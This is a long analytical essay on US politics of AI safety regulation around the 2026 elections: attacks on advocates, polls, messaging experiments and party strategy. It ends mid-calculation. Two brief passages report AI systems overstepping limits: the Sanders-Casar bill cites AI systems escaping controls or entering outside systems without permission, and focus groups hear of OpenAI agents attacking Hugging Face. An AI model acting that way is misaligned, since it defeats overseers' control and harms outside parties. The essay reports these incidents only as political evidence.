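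Hashim concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. New Jersey's 2nd congressional district may be one exception. In *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) partly attributes a surprise Democratic win there to data centers. Three days after the election, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) added in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI had probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. This seems the best reading of the evidence, although such an indirect effect would be very hard to measure.

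### What a better test would compare

A better test would compare candidates of the same party in similar districts, using the change in their party's margin since 2024 instead of wins and losses:

Effect of a position = (average change for candidates who took it) − (average change for similar candidates who didn't)

Suppose Democrats who campaigned for AI safety rules improved on their party's 2024 margin by 9 points, and similar Democrats who ignored the subject improved by 8. Both groups might have won nearly every race, but the estimated effect of campaigning on AI would be only 1 point, which could easily be due to chance with a few dozen candidates.

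Researchers would need separate comparisons for candidates who supported safety tests, opposed data centers or benefited from a super PAC's money, because voters could react differently to each. They would also have to choose the candidates and define a close race before the election. For example, White's tracker counts a race as competitive if forecasters call it a toss-up or say it leans toward one party, according to *Election results*.

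Candidates choose whether to talk about AI, and those who do may be better campaigners or run where voters are already angry about it. Their results therefore may not show whether the issue itself helped or hurt them. A political network could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which areas see an advertisement about a candidate's record on AI, then comparing votes there with votes elsewhere. Experiments with imaginary candidates also avoid it, but they measure how people say they would vote.

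The Bores race could not show whether AI helped or hurt candidates. Bores and Lasher both campaigned on AI safety, so Democrats who wanted stricter rules could vote for either of them.

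## Did the advocates' own words and proposals provoke the backlash?

Bores and Lasher campaigned on fairly modest AI rules, while other advocates have called for worldwide bans, prison terms and even airstrikes. Opponents quoted some of these more drastic proposals, but their best-known attacks in 2025 and 2026 were mostly about the advocates' donors, employees and motives.

### The airstrike essay

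In March 2023, days after the pause letter, *Time* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. He thought making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years and humanity would not survive a failed first attempt. He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would track sales of advanced chips and cap the computing power anyone could use for training.

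Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. Vice overstated his position when it reported in a headline that he preferred nuclear war to advanced AI. Accepting a risk of war isn't the same as preferring one, but he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

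Yudkowsky's defenders said he was describing an enforceable treaty, not encouraging anyone to attack a data center on their own. They are right that only governments use force in the essay. But most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and he proposed using force against countries that had not signed.

Marc Andreessen used the essay that June in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he listed airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war among the extreme measures that believers in AI risk wanted. But he was already calling for faster development, so the essay gave him an example of extremism rather than a reason to oppose AI safety. The essay also drew attention to the issue, including a question at a White House press briefing.

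### Licenses

Some advocates proposed a less drastic limit, requiring companies to get a government license to develop the most advanced AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes a licensing plan that Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, emailed to several policy groups in April 2023. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan wasn't finished.

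Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench the biggest ones. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replied that rules for frontier models burden rich companies, not startups. Both can be right, because a startup far below the threshold for regulation is exempt, but one that wants to catch up with the leaders eventually has to cross that threshold.

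The tech right made the same objection as Raji, though it wanted far less regulation than she did. In a December 2024 podcast, Andreessen said Biden officials had told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" under government protection and control. His account is hard to check because the meetings were private. Biden's published order required developers of the largest models to submit reports but did not require them to get a license.

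By 2026, critics no longer needed a licensing plan to accuse a company of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks was still accusing Amodei of it. In September, Senator Ted Cruz dismissed warnings from AI insiders as "rent-seeking by giant companies", according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Senator Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, companies that asked for regulation really wanted less competition.

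The charge has some basis, since Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023. It fits Anthropic less well, as its co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

### A blunt book and a gentle essay

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring.

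Even some people who worry about AI disliked the argument. One criticism was that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about weaker AI systems, so nothing we observe before superintelligence could refute it. Others doubted the treaty. One reader, in a discussion of a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the treaty to an agreement not to research nuclear weapons, which a rival could secretly break.

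Opponents also mock vivid predictions. AI 2027, a scenario by a different group of forecasters, describes an AI killing most people with biological weapons in 2030. The newsletter From the New World called it "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality".

The book came out three weeks after Leading the Future launched, so it can't explain the organized opposition. It also didn't stop Steve Bannon from signing a call to ban superintelligence the following month.

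Sacks's best-known attack that October was on a much gentler essay by Clark, which called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media, Clark recommended that AI companies be transparent about what they build and listen to people's concerns. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If Sacks responds this way to a request for transparency, milder proposals would do little to prevent his attacks, though they might still reassure other Republicans.

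### Twenty years in prison

On September 3, 2026, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar released their bill on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is so broad that a court could arguably apply it to models that companies were already selling.

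The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compared the prison terms to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Sanders's office justified the bill by citing recent incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered outside systems without permission.

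On the day Sanders announced the plan, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called "banning advances in artificial intelligence" a profound mistake that would deprive Americans of new medicines and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs. But the pause would stop work on the most advanced models until a department was set up, so ITIF's concern about lost benefits is reasonable.

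The conservative Daily Wire ran the headline *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*. The headline was unflattering but accurate, since the sponsors used the phrase "corporate death penalty" themselves.

Some allies did not fully support Sanders and Casar's bill to ban AI "superintelligence." The Alliance for Secure AI said that the two deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Bannon and Sanders both called for brakes on AI in mid-September, according to Barrett's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (2026), but the bill's two sponsors were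 both progressives.

The bill probably did not provoke Trump's "hoax" posts. Sanders had announced it 11 days earlier, so it could have prompted them, but the posts singled out Amodei, who opposes a ban. Trump also complained to the United Nations that month about a "globalist scheme to control" AI, repeating a position his officials had already taken in New Delhi in February.

### Donors

In November 2025 Sacks blamed distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by effective altruist donors. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few rich people, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt concluded the movement was top-down rather than grassroots.

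A few donors do supply much of the money, but Sacks's claim that this money created public distrust is much weaker. He compared China, where 83% of people in a poll thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, with the United States, where 39% did. The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to show much about the effect of American philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concern.

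Opponents also say the donors are partisan. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan argued in October 2025 that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left, Fortune (2025) reported. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative group Bull Moose Project, says that effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic have made $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of it to Democrats.

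About 86% of the "machine" in the report's title is money that donors had pledged but not yet paid. The report also counts large Democratic donors such as Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, and political donations that may have nothing to do with AI. For example, Moskovitz gave $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris in 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*. Still, according to the report, Moskovitz has given $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans. Republicans have reason to be wary of a movement whose largest donor supports only the other party, even if his grants pay for nonpartisan research.

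Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work". But the attack may well grow. Pirate Wires (2026) warned in August that employees of AI companies had pledged to donate stock that could be worth well over $100 billion to philanthropy.

### Fellows and former officials

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit started with money from Open Philanthropy, pays technology experts to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In 2023 its fellows worked for senators including the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Todd Young. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest, because fellows could work on laws their funders had an interest in.

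Horizon replied that it doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or promote particular policies. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the program would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity.

The program places fellows with both parties, contrary to the charge that it serves only one. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. In the AI industry, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia have also supported a separate program that pays for AI fellows in Congress, according to an article reposted on belfry.rip.

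The charge that Anthropic hired former Biden officials is also accurate but selective. On March 1, 2026, two days after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Sacks posted a question asking where Biden's AI staff had gone and answered, "Anthropic." MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that the post had nearly 60 million views. Anthropic had hired Tarun Chhabra from Biden's National Security Council and Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on economic policy in the White House.

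But in August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, counted 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta (*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, 2026). The count doesn't adjust for company size, but it does show that Anthropic was not unusual in hiring these people. OpenAI's president, meanwhile, was helping to fund the campaign against strict AI rules.

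Amodei responded to Sacks's earlier accusations by saying that AI should be "a matter of policy over politics" and that Anthropic hired from both parties. The company later added a policy official from Trump's first term to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*. In May 2026 it also gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association. Trump still attacked Amodei in September.

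The hiring may have contributed to the backlash. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that it had annoyed people working on AI in the Trump administration. This is better evidence of what caused the backlash than Sacks's public posts, because officials have less reason to exaggerate irritation they haven't made public.

### Johnston's 10,000 posts

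Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, tried to find out who was behind the attacks that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published on September 25, he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each appeared over time.

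The nine include calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models) and arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. All nine were circulating before September and rose sharply after Coxon resigned on September 8.

Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He named Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, among others. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But he also found frequent critics with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

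The analysis is good evidence of what these accounts said and when, but it can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Johnston picked the accounts because they were spreading the attacks, and a random sample of critical posts might contain many more ordinary users. Keyword searches also tend to find the arguments the researcher already has in mind.

The sudden rise isn't strong evidence of coordination either, because Coxon's thread had 173 million views, enough to set off many independent replies in the same few days. Payments, shared instructions or near-identical wording would be more convincing. Johnston had looked for near-identical wording in January, in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, which pointed to suspicious similarities between conservative influencers' posts against a bill to restrict chip sales to China.

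Johnston also takes part in the dispute. His group campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, and he attributes "less-than-pure motivations" to the industry figures he studied. But he concedes that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism.

### What opponents cited

These are some of the most prominent attacks since 2023.

| Date | Opponent | Occasion | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
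| June 2023 | Marc Andreessen | Warnings of extinction | Cult-like beliefs and extreme restrictions |
| October 2025 | David Sacks | Clark's essay | Fear-mongering to win favorable rules |
| November 2025 | David Sacks | Public distrust of AI | Effective altruist funding |
| March 2026 | David Sacks | Anthropic's dispute with the military | Former Biden officials at Anthropic |
| September 2026 | ITIF | Announcement of the Sanders-Casar bill | Lost benefits of AI |
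| September 2026 | Ted Cruz and Rick Scott | Warnings from AI insiders | Companies seeking protection from competitors |
| September 2026 | Accounts that Johnston studied | Coxon's resignation | Effective altruism, "woke" politics, METR and others |

Only Andreessen and ITIF objected mainly to drastic proposals. The list is not a random sample, and Sacks accounts for three of the seven rows, but it suggests that opponents found much to object to even when nobody was proposing anything drastic.

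Attacks on funding and affiliation are also more useful to opponents than attacks on what advocates have said. A complaint about effective altruist money applies to every group that takes it, however modest its demands, while Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes don't discredit a company that asks for transparency rules. For Republican voters, a link to Biden is a far clearer party cue than any detail of AI policy.

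Extreme ideas can still create opponents who later complain about something else. For example, the paper on global surveillance alarmed bayeslord of e/acc.

### Should advocates have been more moderate?

Advocates can be blunt about the danger without demanding a drastic remedy. Coxon and Amodei both gave stark warnings in September 2026, but Amodei asked companies to slow down rather than stop. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling in which AI's salience rose more in one week than in the previous year. Possible 2028 presidential candidates then rushed out plans. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland proposed AI regulation, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a law on independent oversight.

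This is the best evidence that blunt warnings help, though both governors are Democrats and Trump's "hoax" campaign began in the same week. The warnings seem to have drawn attention and opposition at the same time. They came from people inside the industry, so outsiders might not get the same response.

The evidence on drastic remedies is weaker. A movement's most extreme members can make its moderates look reasonable or discredit them, which sociologists call the "radical flank effect." The Alliance for Secure AI could call its approach "more measured" because Sanders and Casar had gone further. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, like the Sanders-Casar bill, would require government approval before advanced models are released. But Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licenses in 2023, and the Trump administration was moving toward outside audits, so Schiff may not have needed Sanders to make his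 idea look acceptable.

Drastic proposals also strengthen the suspicion that audits are a first step toward a ban. A Republican asked to support audits can now cite the Sanders-Casar bill as evidence.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that moderation also has a drawback, because few people will turn out for a hedged demand, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does. It recommends a broader coalition that draws on public anger at AI executives. But such anger can be dangerous. In 2026 attackers threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and, days later, shot at his door. Nobody was hurt, and most prominent AI safety advocates condemned the attacks, according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*.

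Advocates could have weakened the attacks on their funding and staff by being more open, without changing what they said about AI. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said in 2023 that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". This would not have satisfied Sacks, but Alstott's request to keep his plan off the internet made an ordinary policy proposal look like something to hide.

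## Which arguments about AI risk persuade voters of both parties?

Voters in both parties respond well to the argument that AI companies should be held responsible for the harm they cause, especially harm to children. When people are asked to choose among several worries about AI, they tend not to choose extinction. But most of the evidence shows what people already agree with, and very few experiments report whether a message changed minds in each party.

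If 80% of people agree with a statement in a poll, it may not have persuaded any of them, since they could have believed it all along. Some researchers present arguments from both sides before asking for an opinion, which gives a better idea of whether support would survive a public debate. To measure persuasion, though, researchers have to show a message to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who didn't see it:

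Effect of a message = (support among people who saw it) − (support among people who didn't)

They also need to calculate this separately for each party, because a message can persuade both parties and still divide them. Here is an invented example about support for safety tests:

| Message | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| AI and children | 66% | 66% | 0 points |
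| AI and billionaires | 78% | 64% | 14 points |

The message about billionaires wins more supporters overall, and even Republicans support the tests more after seeing it. But it also creates a gap in support between the parties that did not exist before.

### Five quotations without names

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, the conservative group that later signed the letter to the Senate for binding AI standards. The survey combined a national sample with larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Participants read five statements about AI in random order, without learning who had made them.

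| Speaker | Main claim | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress from AI could make life vastly better | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

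Almost as many people disagreed with Andreessen (31%) as agreed with him. Fewer disagreed with Sacks (21%) or Altman (18%), and more than 40% took no side on each of their statements.

The Pope's lead doesn't show that religious language works best. He asks for very little, and someone who thinks developers should have morals can still oppose every AI law. Hawley makes a much harsher accusation. To test religious language, researchers would have to word the same claim in both religious and secular terms, and they don't seem to have done this for AI.

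The survey's questions about company accountability are more useful to AI safety advocates. About 70% of voters wanted to hold a company liable if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant, compared with 43% if it gave incorrect study help. Voters were therefore about as willing to penalize a company for a catastrophe as for the death of a child. Support in the conservative states tended to be above the national average. But the question was about penalties after the damage, and some people who favor those may not want the government to test models beforehand.

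### Candidates who support liability or preemption

The institute also ran a randomized experiment. Each participant considered a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one of three positions, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone classified 2024 Trump voters and conservatives who hadn't voted as Republican-aligned, and defined Democratic-aligned voters in the same way.

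| Candidate's position | Democratic-aligned voters | Republican-aligned voters |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies liable for harms to children | Favorable | Favorable |
| Limit state AI laws | Unfavorable | Unfavorable in red states, favorable in blue states |
| Speed up permits for power for AI data centers | Unfavorable | Roughly neutral nationally |

In red states (the 17 where Trump did best in 2024), voters of both parties turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption. Voters did not turn against these candidates in blue states (the 16 where Trump did worst, plus Washington, D.C.) or in purple states.

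The institute has campaigned against preemption, and its earlier surveys reported strong opposition to it. Toscano and Stone say they tried to keep the questions neutral, and some participants complained that the survey favored the AI industry. They conclude that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners", but they also report that Republicans in blue states favored Republican candidates who backed preemption. The wording may matter too, because a candidate who wants to limit state AI laws sounds different from one who wants federal rules, which most Trump voters preferred in Politico's poll.

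Because the institute assigned the positions at random, we can be fairly confident that voters preferred liability to preemption. We can be less sure how many votes either position would change. People are poor judges of what would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise taking voters' answers on this "with a grain of salt".

### Opinion after hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey from July and August 2025. The researchers briefed 1,202 adults on proposals to regulate AI, then showed them arguments for and against. Experts from each side had checked that the arguments were the best available.

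| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before companies use AI for decisions such as hiring or lending | 84% | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits of such AI, with problems fixed | 82% | 78% | 78% |
| Disclosure of how companies trained such AI, if the government asks | 77% | 76% | 74% |
| Ban on deepfakes in political advertisements | 83% | 78% | 80% |
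| Labels on deepfakes shared in public | 83% | 81% | 80% |
| Treaty banning weapons that fire without human control | 75% | 77% | 74% |

Between 77% and 84% of participants found the arguments for testing and audits convincing, while 59% to 69% found the arguments against them convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation. At least a third of participants must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing, and most people still chose regulation.

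Republicans supported the tests about as much as Democrats. In the Annenberg survey, which asked about the government's record rather than specific rules, the parties were much further apart. Many Republicans seem to dislike "regulation" in general more than particular rules.

The survey was limited to AI that makes decisions about people and didn't cover frontier models that might help build weapons or escape human control. It also had no comparison group that skipped the arguments, so we can't tell whether the arguments changed anyone's opinion. Support for testing was already 81% in the program's 2024 survey, which suggests that opinion was stable and the public wasn't newly persuaded.

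### Children and jobs against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), a study that advocates often cite, ranked 18 messages about AI using a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

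Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and were worst or second-worst in most groups. Messages about weapons did modestly well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, so they may be the best way to raise a catastrophic risk with Republicans.

A ranking like this puts some message last even if all 18 persuade people. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that when pollsters asked about extinction by itself, 59% of people agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more. So most people accept the warning, but it does poorly when compared with more familiar worries.

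The first-place result for jobs also calls for caution. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children performed more consistently across different wordings. Another reason for caution is that the ranking supports the paper's own case for mobilizing the public through everyday worries.

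*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a British experiment that supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms, and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms motivated people most, scoring 100 on an index where job losses scored 58 and extinction 14. But the environmental message might not suit the United States, where it could be one of the most partisan because the parties already disagree about whether AI will harm the environment.

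None of this shows that talking about extinction does damage. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Extinction stories raised concern about catastrophe, and people stayed just as worried about present harms. This is evidence against the complaint that such warnings distract the public from bias and other existing problems. Politicians and journalists have less time than survey participants, however, and might still neglect one set of risks for the other.

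Longer arguments may work better, at least on willing listeners. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk that Soares gave about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. But these people had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and 93% already thought the risk should be a global priority.

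### Can a message change support for regulation?

In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to read a mock news article about AI's benefits, one about its risks, or only a short definition. The article about risks raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale and lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points. The article about benefits made people like AI more but didn't reduce their support for regulation, which suggests that people can be optimistic about AI and still support regulating it. The article about risks combined several of them, so we can't tell which ones changed people's views, and the main results don't separate Democrats from Republicans.

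News about jobs alone may be less persuasive. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants read about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. The researchers expected the news to increase support for regulation, particularly among people whose own kind of job it covered, but found only modest effects on average.

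Messages about jobs can also help one party more than they help AI policy. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reported that more voters in both camps wanted the government to put displaced workers ahead of tech companies' profits than wanted it to help the companies innovate, by 50% to 24% among Trump voters and 67% to 15% among Harris voters. But Blue Rose, which works with Democrats, also combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. A Republican politician who saw that result would have good reason to treat the message as an attack.

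ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes an advertisement script in the Blue Rose report for saying that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the script, because the effect of a false claim doesn't show what an accurate one would achieve. But the script was only one example, so the objection doesn't refute the overall pattern across more than 1,000 videos.

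### A real incident, and the China reply

Conservatives may find catastrophic risk more believable when they hear about an actual event. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how separate focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI in July and August 2026. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script replaced their warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard the story, and many were horrified by it.

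This fits the suspicion that AI executives warn about danger to get favorable rules. But the groups were small and not random samples, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, the August version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made skeptics more willing to listen.

The conservatives in these groups worried about China more than the liberals did, and some of the men objected that American rules wouldn't bind China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so people who raise this objection don't always oppose limits.

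Opponents of AI rules can exploit voters' worry that China might take the lead in AI. A poll by America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred to limit rapid AI development, but support for restrictions softened when people considered this possibility. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* later found that most voters in April 2026 still chose stricter rules when forced to weigh them against a possible Chinese lead, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. The argument about China weakens support, though it usually doesn't eliminate it. Messages that never mention China therefore probably look more persuasive in a survey than they would in a real campaign.

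### Arguing from the other side's values

Moral reframing means defending a policy with values that its opponents hold. The social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). They noticed that environmental campaigns mostly appealed to harm and care, which liberals emphasize more than conservatives do. They gave some participants a message about damage to nature and others one about pollution as contamination, with pictures such as one of a person drinking dirty water. The contamination message largely eliminated the difference in environmental attitudes between liberals and conservatives.

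In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer found similar effects on other issues. Conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals became more supportive of military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people get ahead. Few people argue this way unprompted. When the researchers asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, only 9% appealed to conservative values.

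Later research gives reasons to expect smaller effects:

- Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, found that stressing jobs, health or community did no better than the usual argument about climate risks.
- A 2024 experiment by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, included a climate message about loyalty, authority and purity. The best of its 11 approaches, which was a different one, raised support for climate policy by less than 3 points.
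- Argyle et al. (2025) had an AI model argue with Americans about immigration and education. Its arguments changed minds, but tailoring them to each person added little.

None of these studies repeated Feinberg and Willer's experiments exactly, so they don't refute the original findings. But they suggest that advocates shouldn't count on erasing a party gap by changing their vocabulary.

The conservative values that most obviously apply to AI are protecting the nation, the family and human dignity. There is little evidence on arguments that appeal to these values, and it doesn't always fit the theory. In the Engagious groups, the argument that AI is "dehumanizing" did well, but slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. A proper test would give voters liberal and conservative arguments for the same rule, such as safety tests for frontier models, and compare the results by party.

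Presenting AI regulation as a matter of social justice may make it harder to win Republican support. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to encourage this view with concrete examples of harm to marginalized communities. Such examples may well help people understand bias, but in the Idaho legislature, a bill won Republican votes after its sponsor stopped talking about racial bias and talked about transparency instead.

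### From a survey to a campaign

Participants in most of these studies didn't know who was speaking, but voters in a real campaign usually do. A Democrat who agrees with an anonymous complaint about rich elites may like it less after learning that Josh Hawley wrote it. In experiments by Druckman and colleagues, people followed their own party even when its argument was weaker, once the parties seemed far apart. The best message for AI rules could therefore become much less persuasive if Trump explicitly attacks it.

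People in surveys also have to pay attention, whereas voters can skip an advertisement. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade people moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034, or about 1 point. Advertisements differ from chatbots, but the comparison suggests that survey effects may not carry over to daily life. Effects can also fade. In one experiment, AI-written messages against election rumors immediately raised confidence in elections, but researchers did not find an effect of that size after the vote.

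New experiments may not settle which messages work for whom. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) proposes an experiment in which 600 to 800 Americans think about either their economic or their cultural identity, to see whether this changes their views on AI policy. A sample that size could reliably detect differences between identity groups only if they were at least around half a standard deviation, which is more than the whole effect of the chatbot conversation. Differences between parties in response to a message would probably be smaller, so measuring them would require much larger samples.

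Even a persuasive message may win support for the wrong policy. The Blue Rose script ended with guaranteed jobs, housing and health care rather than safety tests. In an older experiment by Golin and Rauh, workers who learned about their risk of losing their job to automation became more interested in joining a union but no more interested in retraining. Similarly, a parent who worries about chatbots may be satisfied with a law that covers only chatbots.

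Advocates who name the specific rules they want may be able to win support for them without first convincing voters that AI might kill everyone. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that participants supported six specific policies, including government testing, incident reports and a way to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Larger randomized studies would need to confirm this finding.

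## Should advocates stay nonpartisan or ally with a party?

Rules that are popular in both parties can still fail in Congress, so AI safety advocates also have to decide which politicians to work with. They could stay nonpartisan, ally with the more receptive party, or set up separate organizations that speak to each party in its own terms. In late 2026 the Democrats were more receptive. They planned to introduce many AI bills after taking control of Congress in January, whereas the outgoing Republican-led Congress had declined to pass restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

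### How many Republicans does a bill need?

The Democratic caucus will have 56 of the 100 senators when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. As of December 2, Democrats had won 259 of the 435 House seats, and three more were undecided (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

For any step in passing a law:

Republicans needed = votes required − Democratic seats + Democrats who vote no

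If every member votes and no Democrat defects, the results are:

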